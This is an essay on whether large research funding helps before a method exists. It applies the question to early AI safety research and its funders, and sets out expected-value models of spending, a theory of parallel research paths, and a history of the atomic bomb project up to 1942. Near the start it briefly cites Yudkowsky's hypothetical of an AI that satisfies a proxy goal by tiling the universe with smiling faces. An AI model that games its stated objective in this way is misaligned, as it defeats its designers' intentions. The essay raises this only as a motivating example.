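# Funding research on a hard problem before a method exists, and what this meant for early AI safety

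## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is research on preventing harmful outcomes from artificial intelligence systems. The field barely existed in 2013. Its best-known organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, ended that year with five full-time employees, of whom only Eliezer Yudkowsky was a researcher. MIRI was founded in 2000 but had worked mostly on outreach until it turned to technical research in 2013. The research instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review* counts five workshops with 35 participants, mostly graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers. Three of the 35 held university posts at assistant professor level or above. The review describes MIRI's task as creating a new field.

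Money and people were both scarce. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts the combined 2014 spending of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford at $1.75 million. Those two organizations did almost all the work then called AI safety. The estimate leaves out computer scientists who studied related subjects, such as software verification, for other reasons.

These people worried most about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A designer has to give the system some stand-in for the intention, such as a score, a rule or a set of approved examples, and a capable system may find ways to satisfy the stand-in that nobody wanted. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI told to increase the number of smiling faces does better by covering the universe with them than by making anyone happy. Besides stating the goal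 correctly, designers have to make sure that the system still pursues it in situations unlike those they tested, and when it is far more capable than it was during testing.

There was no agreed way to do this. MIRI (2014) listed disagreements from an October 2013 strategy meeting with outside critics. Participants differed over whether to start with logical or statistical techniques, whether the hardest questions should wait for better AI tools, and whether failures like the smiling faces were plausible at all.

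MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013) sets out the argument for funding research on "Friendly AI", the institute's name for a machine intelligence with goals that are good for people. The argument starts from the premises that the long-run future of humanity matters most and that this future depends more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else. It follows that there is a strong presumption in favour of any project that makes this development go better. The last premise is that Friendly AI research is the most promising such project, which gives a strong presumption in favour of doing it. The post singles out this last premise as the most dubious and the one with the thinnest literature. A doctoral thesis and a forthcoming book defended the premises about importance, but hardly anyone had examined whether the research would help.

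Some donors were already close to acting. Holden Karnofsky co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell and advised the foundation Good Ventures as part of his job. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he says that risks to humanity's survival seemed short of funding, and that he would start trying to fund work on them with less money than Good Ventures had. He also wanted to know more first. His hesitation is understandable, because a donor with $50 million in 2014 would have had nearly thirty times what the whole field spent in a year, and it was unclear whom to hire or for what work.

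Can a research field use large sums well when its problem is important and urgent but nobody has an approach that experts expect to work? Or must basic research supply an approach first? Giving large sums too early may fill the field with salaries and weak projects, but a donor who waits may find that no amount of money can replace the years of slow work that should have come first.

### Six terms

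In this report, a *method* is an approach that informed people expect to solve the problem if someone puts enough work into it. Someone painting a long fence has a method in this sense, but a parent whose baby will not sleep has only suggestions to try, with no expectation that enough work on any of them will succeed.

*Basic research* is work meant to explain how something behaves, without a product or cure as its immediate output. A child who takes a clock apart to see why it ticks, rather than to repair it, is doing basic research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international guide to collecting data on research, distinguishes basic research from applied research and experimental development, but it requires all three to have uncertain outcomes. The risk of failure therefore does not by itself show that a method is missing. A drug may fail in its last clinical trial even though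 its developers knew exactly which trial to run.

To *absorb* funding is to turn extra money into extra progress, not just extra spending. A restaurant with one stove can serve few more dinners by hiring a third cook. AI Impacts gives an example from AI safety. If a researcher left a lightly funded nonprofit for a company such as OpenAI, they would cost roughly ten times as much in its estimates, but the value of their work might change by quite a different factor. Total spending is therefore poor evidence of absorption, though it is often the only figure available.

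A *crash programme* is a large, deadline-driven effort in which people accept waste to save time. For example, a couple whose caterer cancels two days before the wedding might order food from three others and throw some of it away, which would be foolish if they had six months to spare.

*Serial time* is the calendar time that a project needs for steps that must follow one another, however many people it hires. The usual example is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are involved. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, a 2013 post, Yudkowsky named the depth of serial research as the most likely reason that safety work would come too late, because he expected ordinary AI development to be easier to divide among many people. A commenter replied that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks naturally serial, and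 that new areas of mathematics have opened up quickly as a result. On that view, serial time depends partly on how researchers organise themselves, and a donor might be able to pay to shorten it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* has since applied the idea to research that AI systems carry out.

A *staged commitment* is a promise of large funding that the funder releases in steps, each depending on the results of the last. Parents make a staged commitment when they rent a violin for a year and promise to buy a good one if the child is still practising by then. The promise matters as much as the steps because it gives people a reason to prepare for the later money.

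### Three degrees of ignorance

The statement that a problem has no method can describe very different states of knowledge.

A problem may lack a method because nobody knows the principle a solution would rest on. Doctors facing a new disease of unknown cause cannot say whether to look for a vaccine, a drug or a cleaner water supply. In other cases people know the principle but have no working process. Physicists had a solid theoretical understanding of nuclear fission by the late 1930s, as the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang note in *Moonshot Science* (2016), but nobody then knew how to produce enough of the right material for a bomb. Sometimes a process exists but costs too much. Biologists could sequence DNA before the Human Genome Project began, but they could not afford to read some three billion letters of it with the techniques they had.

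A rough way to tell these states apart is to ask what an expert could tell a funder. If the obstacle is cost, the expert can give a price per unit and multiply it by the number of units needed. If the principle is known but the process is missing, the expert can't give a reliable price but can usually list the candidate routes and say something about each. If the principle is unknown, any list is a guess and may not include the answer. Extra money has an obvious use when the obstacle is cost and a fairly clear one when there are routes to try, so the donor's question is hardest to answer when the principle is unknown.

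MIRI described its own subject with a similar ordering, a spectrum from philosophy through mathematics to engineering, and placed one of its 2013 papers far toward the philosophy end. Not every problem follows this order, though. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, policy scholars quoted in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, point out that the first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, without basic research. People had a working process long before anyone could explain it, so a funder who insisted on understanding first would have turned it down.

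Sarewitz and Nelson offer rules for identifying where research is most likely to succeed, without concluding that understanding is dispensable. The blog post *Three rules for technological fixes* lists them. The technology must embody most of the link between cause and effect, people must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and the research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists. AI safety in 2013 had neither such a core nor such criteria. In the operations instalment of *2013 in Review* (2013), MIRI admits that it had not found numerical measures that did a decent job of tracking what it cared about. A donor could count workshops and papers, but had no way to tell whether alignment was any closer. The rules are good advice for choosing among developed technologies, but less helpful for learning how the first core comes about.

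Many disputes about funding are about which of these states a problem is in. Advocates who compared curing cancer with landing on the Moon assumed that the principles were known, whereas Casadevall and Fang think that the basic biology was missing in the 1970s. There is a similar disagreement about alignment. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares published *A note about differential technological development*, which treats serial time as a scarce resource. In the discussion below it, one participant holds that nobody yet knows what solving alignment would involve, even in principle. On this view, a large engineering workforce would have little to do until someone gets past asking "how does one even do this?", but might have an enormous amount to do after that. Another participant thinks that a practical craft of alignment, without a full theory, could be good enough for systems of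 limited ability, which could then help extend the craft to stronger ones.

A donor who believed the first of these people would pay a few theorists for a long time, while one who believed the second would hire engineers at once. The two donors could agree about philanthropy, risk and the importance of the problem, and still argue for years about how much to give.

### Early money, late money and the cases people remember

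The table sorts four programmes by when they were funded and what happened to their goals. Funding was "early" if it came before informed people had an approach they expected to work, and "late" if it came after.

| | Goal reached | Goal not reached |
|---|---|---|
| **Money came early** | Polio vaccine, 1934–1955 | US "war on cancer", 1970s |
| **Money came late** | Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Doubling of the US medical research budget, 1998–2003 |

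Some of these placements are debatable. The doubling of the US medical research budget had no single goal, so calling it a failure requires first saying what it was meant to achieve. The atomic bomb fits neither row well, because expert opinion on whether anyone could build one in time changed after the first money was spent.

All four cells contain cases, but the best-known argument on the subject uses only two. Casadevall and Fang argue that a large, goal-directed programme succeeds when researchers already understand the underlying science. They cite the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the treatment of AIDS and the human genome as successes, and trace all four to earlier basic research. The only failure they cite is the war on cancer. They discuss no programme that succeeded with early funding or failed with late funding, so the pattern is weaker than it looks.

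Famous projects are also a biased sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that funders back 100 programmes before a method exists and 10 of them reach their goal. If historians remember 8 of the 10 successes and only 5 of the 90 failures, a reader will find 13 cases and a success rate of about 60 per cent, when the true rate was 10 per cent. The record can also understate the success rate if the failures were expensive enough to become scandals. A few famous programmes can therefore show that success is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens.

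Hindsight also makes it hard to judge whether the science was ready. Casadevall and Fang count AIDS among the problems where it was, since biologists had studied retroviruses for decades, and the first antiretroviral drug was a compound that chemists had made in 1964 in the hope of treating cancer. But the first cases appeared in 1981 and researchers did not discover the virus until 1983, so a funder in 1981 could not have known that the relevant research was on retroviruses. Once a problem is solved, it is easy to pick out the earlier knowledge that mattered and conclude that the field was ready. A fair test would use only what informed people believed when funders committed the money, and that is often hard to recover.

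In the table, success means reaching the stated goal. Casadevall and Fang use a broader standard. They credit the war on cancer with a better understanding of the disease at the molecular level, which later led to new drugs, and with knowledge that sped up the work on HIV. They conclude that the risk in such programmes is low even when no cure is found. These by-products were real and some were large, but almost any big research budget will produce some. The same money spent on something else would also have produced some, and Casadevall and Fang do not make that comparison. Counting by-products as success would also make it hard to identify a programme that failed.

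For AI safety, counting by-products is riskier still. Better treatments are useful even if they come twenty years late and for a different disease, but a solution to alignment may be worth very little if it comes after the systems it was meant for. Some by-products could also do harm. Soares argues that research which advances alignment but also makes AI more capable usually does more harm than good, because it leaves less time for other alignment work that has to be done in sequence.

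## The arguments for and against spending early

In 2014, nobody knew whether solving alignment would cost ten million dollars or ten billion. That year Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a model of what he calls problems of unknown difficulty, which are one-off problems whose cost nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. The model gives donors a reason to spend early, and it is simple enough that readers can see which assumptions a more cautious donor would reject.

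### What ignorance about cost implies

Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a difficulty, D, which nobody knows in advance. In his model, researchers solve the whole problem once total spending reaches D and achieve nothing before then. He suggests, as a rough test, that we don't know even the order of magnitude of D if we would give no range from X to 10X more than a 30 per cent chance of containing it.

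Someone this ignorant has little reason to think that the problem will cost between $10 million and $100 million rather than between $100 million and $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt therefore gives every tenfold range the same probability, from x, the lowest cost at which a solution is plausible, up to y, the highest. On a logarithmic scale, where each multiplication by ten is a step of the same length, the distance from x to y is log(y/x). A field that has spent a total of z has covered the distance log(z/x), and its chance of success is the fraction covered:

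chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If x is $1 million and y is $10 billion, the range covers four powers of ten, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points. Doubling spending covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so it adds about 7.5 points. Going from $1 million to $2 million therefore helps as much as going from $5 billion to $10 billion, which costs 5,000 times as much.

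Failed spending also changes the odds, provided that people would have recognised a solution. If the first $10 million fails to solve the problem, D must be above $10 million, and the probability is spread over only the three remaining powers of ten. The chance that the next unit of money solves the problem is 1/(z × (ln y − ln z)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For the next million dollars, this is about 1.4 per cent after $10 million of failure and about 0.04 per cent after $1 billion. Spending has risen a hundredfold, but the chance has fallen only about thirtyfold, because the same total probability is now spread over one power of ten instead of three.

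These numbers support the case for spending early. A $50 million gift has about a 26 per cent chance of paying for the solution if the field has already spent $10 million without success, but about a 2 per cent chance if it has spent $1 billion.

This result does not depend much on giving every power of ten the same weight. Cotton-Barratt also tries a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high values, and finds that the chance of success from the next unit of spending is α/z, where the constant α sets the thickness of the tail. In both versions, the value of the next dollar is roughly inversely proportional to what the field has already spent.

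The formula's other assumptions matter more. Cotton-Barratt notes that if part of the work has a large known cost, spending less than that cannot succeed. If a slow but certain method is known, the chance of success jumps once spending is enough to pay for it. Some problems may be impossible to solve. People also often know that they are not close to a solution. Whatever the formula gives, spending another $100 today has almost no chance of producing a fusion reactor today.

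In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field of separate problems should also show logarithmic returns, with each tenfold increase in spending yielding roughly the same benefit, because researchers tend to solve the easy problems first. He adds that this approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. AI safety was at its beginning in 2014, the stage at which the model makes spending look most attractive but is also least reliable.

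The model also measures resources by the useful work they pay for, and a very small field may be unable to use a large gift well. If $50 million bought only as much useful work as $5 million had bought before, the chance in the young field would fall from 26 per cent to about 6 per cent, which is still higher than the 2 per cent in the older field. This problem therefore weakens the case for early money, and defeats it if the young field can use almost none of the gift.

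### Several routes at once

A donor who decides to spend must still choose between backing one route and backing several. The economist Richard Nelson studied this choice for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommends backing several routes when the technical advance sought is large, nobody can tell which route is best, and early prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

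He gave a worked example in 1961, which Scherer (2011) retells in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one and a poor one otherwise.

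The table shows the averages for one to five prototypes built at the same time. The last column adds $1 million for every month the project takes.

| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Average cost | Average months | Cost including time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0m | 58.0 | $148.0m |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0m | 50.8 | $138.8m |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8m | 46.5 | $137.3m |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5m | 43.9 | $140.4m |
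| 5 | 92% | $103.9m | 42.3 | $146.2m |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. The second costs $10 million but raises the chance of a good design by 24 percentage points, and a good design saves $50 million, so the second prototype saves $12 million on average. The third raises the chance by only 14 points and saves about $7 million, which is less than it costs, so it is worth building only if saving time is also worth money. The fourth adds less than 9 points and is not worth building even then. Each new prototype helps only if all the earlier ones have turned out badly, which becomes less likely with every addition. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports RAND's finding that extra routes add little beyond three or four.

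All these figures depend on the funder being in a hurry. Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With at most three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson recommends running more projects and spending faster on each if time is important. If it is not, he writes in a footnote that Lenfle quotes, a funder should pay for more background research before starting development.

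It is doubtful how much of this applies to a problem without a method. In Nelson's example, even a poor design eventually becomes a working fighter, so the Air Force is uncertain only about cost and time. A donor to AI safety in 2014 had to consider that every approach might fail.

Scherer examines a case closer to that, in which each attempt has only a 1 per cent chance of success. His example is drug companies testing molecules on animals. Each attempt costs $1,000, and a success is worth $25,000 a year, with benefits counted up to year 25. If a company runs all its attempts at once, the most profitable plan is to make 108, which gives a 66 per cent chance of success. If it can spread them over four years and stop once one works, the best plan allows for as many as 264 and raises the chance to 93 per cent. Most of the gain in profit comes from moving from one round of attempts to two.

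The limit of three or four routes therefore applies when each has fairly good odds. When the odds are long and the prize is large, funding a hundred can be worthwhile. But it helps the drug company that each test gives a clear result and that, by Scherer's assumption, one molecule's failure doesn't affect the next one's chances.

### When every route lacks the same idea

Scherer warns that routes may not be independent, for example when one organisation runs them all and favours one broad technical approach. This lack of independence can have a very large effect, as an invented example shows.

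If each of four independent routes to a solution has a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. A donor who funds all four therefore has about a 59 per cent chance of at least one success.

Now suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that all four routes lack the same necessary idea, in which case none can work. Otherwise, each has a two-thirds chance of success. A single route still has a 20 per cent chance overall (two thirds of 30 per cent). But the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is only about 30 per cent, and even a hundred routes could not raise this above 30 per cent, because there is a 70 per cent chance that they would all lack the necessary idea.

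A donor looking at one route could not tell whether the routes are independent or may share a missing idea, but failures would show the difference. If three independent routes fail, the fourth still has a 20 per cent chance of success. If the routes may share a missing idea, three failures make it almost certain that they do, and the fourth has a chance of about 1 per cent. In that case, trying routes in turn saves a lot of money, because the donor can stop after the early failures.

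In the same example, if basic research lowered the chance of a missing idea from 70 per cent to 50, a single route would have a 33 per cent chance of success, better than any number of routes had before. This is the best argument for supplying a method first. It assumes that someone knows which basic research to do, and people often discover that an idea is missing by trying to build something without it. A donor could also choose routes that rest on different assumptions, for example by funding groups that disagree. That lowers the risk that all the routes lack the same idea, but the donor can't be sure that the groups differ in the way that matters when nobody knows the principle of a solution.

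### Direct work now or later

Early money can also fund work other than attempts at a solution. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2014 that some kinds of work are more valuable when done early and others are less valuable.

Direct research on a distant danger loses value because of what Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that a different danger was more important, that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thinks it is quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

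Setting a direction and growing a movement are both more valuable when done early. People waste more effort the longer they follow a wrong course, and a movement that starts earlier has more time to grow. Ord suggests that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. That figure is more plausible than it sounds, because a group that grows by 20 per cent a year is about 95 times larger after 25 years. Based on surveys of experts, he took 25 to 35 years as a rough guide to when most of the risk from AI would arrive. He therefore recommended that the first decade put more emphasis on choosing directions, improving organisations and attracting people, and that later decades put more on direct research.

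Ord allows exceptions for early research that may show whether a danger is real, make the subject respectable to academics, or keep supporters interested. He also warns that fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Recruits also need useful work when they arrive, and a field without a method may not be able to offer it.

The main objection, from his colleague Cotton-Barratt (2015) in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, is that nobody knows when AI will arrive. Many people will have a chance to work on a danger that comes in 2070, but only those already working on it can help if it comes in 2025. On the logarithmic model, an extra year of work is worth more when the total is small, and the total will be small if AI comes soon. This is a reason to do some direct work immediately to prepare for an early arrival, even though one is unlikely.

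He compares work for "AI soon", meaning within 20 years, with work for "AI later", meaning in the 50 years after that. His first model considers only the direct value of the work and multiplies three ratios:

- how likely AI soon is compared with AI later (median estimate 0.22);
- how well people can aim today's work at AI soon compared with AI later (1.5);
- how much work the later problem will receive in total compared with the sooner one (10).

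The inputs are median guesses from a handful of researchers at the institute, and multiplying them gives 3.3. By this estimate, an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving soon is about three times as valuable as one aimed at AI arriving later, even though AI is much less likely to arrive soon.

In the second model, work done today attracts more work later. Total work on each problem grows exponentially, so anyone who raises the total by 1 per cent now keeps it 1 per cent higher for good. With logarithmic returns, that 1 per cent is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so the time available for work no longer matters. The amount of work already done still matters, because it determines how much more is needed to add 1 per cent. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the sooner one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on AI later is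 about 1.5 times as valuable as work on AI soon.

Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and thinks the truth lies somewhere between. The inputs are too uncertain to settle much. The first model gives about 0.12 with everyone's lowest guesses and 153 with their highest. He concludes only that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and that people may have neglected the scenario in which AI arrives soon. He also assumes that AI safety work has high value, so a donor can use the models to divide a budget between early and late scenarios, but not to establish that direct work without a method achieves anything.

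Ord added a note to his essay accepting the point and saying that the effect can be large. Twelve years later he still recommends a mixture. His *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, gives 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years away. He urges governments to hedge more against an early date, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on one rather than hedging against it. He puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. Starting a research field in 2026 can still be worthwhile on those numbers.

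### Serial time

None of these models includes serial time, the time taken by steps that must be done in order. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, a large enough gift can always make up for a late start. But if a solution needs six results, each building on the one before and each taking two years, the work takes at least twelve years, and a donor who arrives ten years before the deadline is too late no matter how much they give.

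This seems to be a stronger argument for starting early than for spending heavily early. Five researchers at $200,000 a year each would cost $12 million over the twelve years. If they are enough to keep the sequence moving, a donor with $50 million could pay for all of it and have $38 million left. Spending the rest in the first year would not produce the sixth result any sooner.

It is also unclear how long such sequences are in practice. Ord counts them as a reason to start research early, but he is less sure of this reason than of his others because the business examples he knows of involve delays of a couple of years at most. Money can sometimes shorten a sequence too. Scherer and his co-author Merton Peck observed in 1962 that weapons developers started one step before the previous one had yielded all its information, which saved time but wasted some work. People can overlap steps only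 if they know roughly what the next step is, which is easier when they have a method.

### The value of waiting

A donor who waits can earn interest on the money. Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research now with holding it for a year. Spending it now adds a small chance, k/z, of having the solution a year earlier, where z is again the total spent so far and k is larger when the problem looks easier. If B is the benefit of having the solution for one more year and i is the interest rate, the donor should keep spending until kB/z equals i. With 3 per cent interest and an even chance of success before total research reaches a thousand times its current level, total spending should reach about twice the yearly benefit, or about $2 billion for a solution worth $1 billion a year.

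A donor who waits can earn interest, but can gain much more from information. Money spent on the wrong project is gone, whereas a donor who still has it can act on what others have learned since. Economists call this the option value of waiting.

Suppose a donor can afford one full programme and has two candidates, exactly one of which will work. Choosing now gives a 50 per cent chance of picking the right one. Waiting a year would raise that chance to 90 per cent, but the programme might then come too late. Waiting is the better choice unless the risk of being too late is above about 44 per cent. The risk might be that high for an urgent problem, but the donor needs a fairly definite reason to think so.

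But a donor who waits for information relies on other people to produce it. That works in a large field. In 2014, donors waiting for evidence about AI safety were relying mostly on MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. If every donor had waited, there would have been little evidence to learn from.

It may therefore be better to pay for the information. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, drew on about fifty case studies, mainly of military projects, that he and his RAND colleagues made. Projects seldom went to plan. Four of six fighter aircraft ended up with different engines from the ones their designers had intended. But developers could often learn a lot cheaply. Serious problems with a jet engine might appear after the developer had spent $150 million, but a preliminary model costing $5 million to $15 million allowed much better predictions than a design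 study. After spending a third to a half of the full cost, developers could usually tell which engines would be good.

Klein contrasts this with a project whose funders learn nothing useful until they have paid for all of it. Cheap tests can't help in that case, so the funder must decide whether to take the gamble. He found such cases rare in weapons development. Alignment might partly be such a case, because nobody can test a technique on much more capable systems until those systems exist. Early tests would still be worth paying for because they could rule out techniques that fail even on weak systems, but they would leave more uncertainty than an engine test does.

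### Judging work without a method

Cheap tests and lessons from failure are useful only if somebody can tell good work from bad. Engineers can measure whether an engine produces the expected thrust, but MIRI had no comparable measure of progress on alignment. Soares later raised the related worry that funders could not tell real solutions from false ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how much money poor judgement can waste. Suppose that 100 groups apply for equal grants and 10 of them have useful projects. Reviewers with good judgement accept 9 of the 10 useful projects and 9 of the 90 useless ones, so half the money goes to useful work. Reviewers who cannot tell the difference choose at random, so on average a tenth of the money goes to useful work. With a budget of $50 million, good judgement therefore raises the amount spent on useful research from $5 million to $25 million.

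The other $45 million may also do harm. Sudden funding can raise wages and draw people into careers that the field cannot sustain, and a programme that promised too much can provoke a backlash when it fails. Cotton-Barratt saw a similar risk in his own advice. If researchers in a large effort tell the public that AI is coming soon and it does not, people may stop listening to warnings that it will arrive later. He thought careful researchers could guard against this.

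Reviewers learn to judge proposals largely by seeing projects succeed and fail, so a field that nobody funds will not produce experienced reviewers, and waiting does not remove the difficulty of judging proposals. This favours making small early grants to groups with different ideas and holding back a larger sum until reviewers can make better use of it. The donor could commit to paying that sum in stages, but if nobody can measure progress towards a solution, the first payments have to depend on something else. One test might be whether researchers have stated a question precisely enough for another group to check the answer.

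## The atomic bomb, 1939–1945

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists at the time broke up nuclei by firing positively charged particles at them. Nuclei are also positively charged and repel such particles, so only about one in a million hit. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr were also doubtful, as Gosling recounts in *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history. Twelve years after Rutherford's remark, the United States had spent about $2.2 billion and built two kinds of atomic bomb.

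The discovery that changed this came from basic research. In 1934 Enrico Fermi began bombarding elements with neutrons, which can enter a nucleus easily because they carry no charge. He split uranium nuclei without realising it. Other scientists spent years trying to identify what he had made, and in December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that it included barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch concluded that the uranium nuclei had broken in two and released a great deal of energy, a process Frisch called fission. A funder who wanted atomic energy in 1933 could not have asked for this work, because nobody knew that fission was possible.

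Fission also releases neutrons, usually two, which may split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission causes one more, the reaction continues steadily and gives off heat. If each causes two, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and about 80 doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. A bomb needs a chain reaction that finishes before the explosion blows the uranium apart.

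### Small sums, 1939–1941

In 1939 nobody knew whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi, by then at Columbia University, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". The US Army and Navy at first provided no funding, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939, after a letter from Einstein. In February 1940 the committee allocated its first $6,000, for Fermi's experiments.

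Experiments soon gave funders a clearer target. Uranium has several isotopes, which are forms of an element with the same chemistry but different weights. By March 1940 physicists had shown that slow neutrons split the rare isotope uranium-235, which makes up about one in 140 uranium atoms, rather than the common uranium-238. In early 1941 Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified a new element, plutonium, which forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. It proved to split even more readily than uranium-235.

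These results were cheap. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account, lists a $40,000 contract for Columbia in November 1940 and a total of about $300,000 for sixteen projects by November 1941. By then, the government's main radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, wanted evidence that a bomb could matter in the coming war. He found none in two reviews from 1941. According to the first, in May, a bomb was certainly not possible before 1945, and the second, in July, offered no prospect of immediate applications. He changed his mind after reading a draft report by the MAUD Committee (1941), a British group that had begun its work with "more skepticism than belief". The committee concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated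 that a plant making a kilogram a day would cost about £5 million and that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

The British were right that a bomb would work, but wrong about almost everything a funder would need for a budget. They estimated that their plant would cost about $20 million at the exchange rate of the time, whereas the American plant that used the same process cost $500 million. The discouraging American forecast that a bomb would be ready in 1945 was accurate. If Bush had believed both the true date and cost in 1941, he might well have found it harder to argue for the project.

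The committee also warned that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because uranium-235 does not explode below a certain amount, the critical mass. Funders would have to pay for a factory before they could see an explosion. But they could cheaply test many parts of the plan, including how readily uranium-235 splits and how well a process separates it.

The National Academy of Sciences (1941) considered the same question for Bush in November. Its committee put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separation at $50–100 million. On 16 December, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, senior officials approved Bush's plan for physics research, engineering studies and pilot plants, which he expected to cost $4–5 million. Roosevelt approved the November findings in January 1942.

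### Ways to make the explosive

By this point people knew the principle but had no working process. Chemists usually separate substances by using a reaction that affects one and not the other, but uranium's isotopes react in the same way. The only difference anyone could use was weight, and a uranium-238 atom is only about 1 per cent heavier than a uranium-235 atom. Scientists had several ways to exploit this:

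- In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas against a barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. Each pass makes very little difference, so the planned plant had 4,600 stages.
- In electromagnetic separation, a magnet bends the paths of charged uranium atoms. The lighter ones bend more and land in a different collector. A single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram.
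- A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards, much as a dairy separates cream from milk.
- In thermal diffusion, a liquid uranium compound fills the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter isotope tends to collect near the hot wall and rise.

The plutonium route avoided the problem of separating isotopes. Engineers would build a "pile", an early nuclear reactor made of uranium and graphite, and run a slow chain reaction in it. Some of the neutrons would turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists could extract by ordinary reactions because plutonium and uranium are different elements. But in early 1942 nobody had made a pile that sustained a chain reaction. Seaborg's team did not isolate a visible speck of plutonium until August, and a full-scale plant would have to scale up their laboratory process about a billionfold.

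### The decisions of 1942

In May 1942 James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy on the project, had to recommend which processes to build. He thought that five processes, including two kinds of pile, were about equally likely to succeed, and that taking them all to production would cost $500 million. According to Smyth, Conant feared that dropping any one of them might cause a serious delay. The responsible committee could not tell which process was most promising either. On 23 May it recommended pushing gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, the centrifuge and the pile towards production together, a choice that Nelson later defended in his theory of parallel paths.

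Conant also had less technical reasons. Hershberg, in *Conant & the Bomb*, describes his worry that scientists whose process was rejected might complain publicly. Conant also feared that if several methods were likely to work, German scientists would probably find one too, and he thought a three-month delay might be fatal. Evidence that the problem was solvable therefore made him want to spend faster. Roosevelt approved the programme in June, asking only whether Bush had the money. The proposed budget for 1943 was about $84 million.

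In September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the Manhattan Project. He asked the physicists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. They said within a factor of ten. Groves, whom Lenfle quotes, compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

On 12 November, Groves's committee cancelled the centrifuge, the first process to be dropped. Westinghouse had built a model, but vibration kept breaking its parts, and a full plant would have needed tens of thousands of machines. The decision fits the usual theory of parallel approaches.

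The committee took a much larger risk with the other three processes at the same meeting. Engineers normally build a pilot plant, a small working version that exposes faults before anyone pays for the full one, but the committee decided to go straight to full-scale plants. The main American diffusion group had not yet produced any uranium-235, and the chemical company DuPont, which Groves wanted to build the plutonium plants, thought mass production by 1945 was unlikely. Groves told DuPont to start design and construction on 1 December. According to Gosling, Fermi's pile in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

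In his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), Bush put construction costs at $150 million for the diffusion plant, $100 million for the piles, $20 million for heavy water (an alternative to graphite in piles), and $10 million for a small electromagnetic plant. With operating and other costs, the total came to about $400 million, of which $85 million was already available. He added that nobody could estimate the amount even approximately. In June he had hoped to narrow the four methods to one or two within six months, but three remained. Roosevelt approved the plan on 28 December. Gosling gives the sum as $500 million, and the project eventually cost more than four times that.

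The table sets these sums beside what people knew when the government approved or planned them.

| Date | US government money | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | Fission releases energy and neutrons |
| November 1940 | $40,000 | Slow neutrons split uranium-235 |
| By November 1941 | About $300,000 in total | British and American reviewers expected a uranium-235 bomb to work |
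| December 1941 | $4–5 million | Several processes might supply the material |
| June 1942 | About $84 million for 1943 | Four processes looked feasible and none led |
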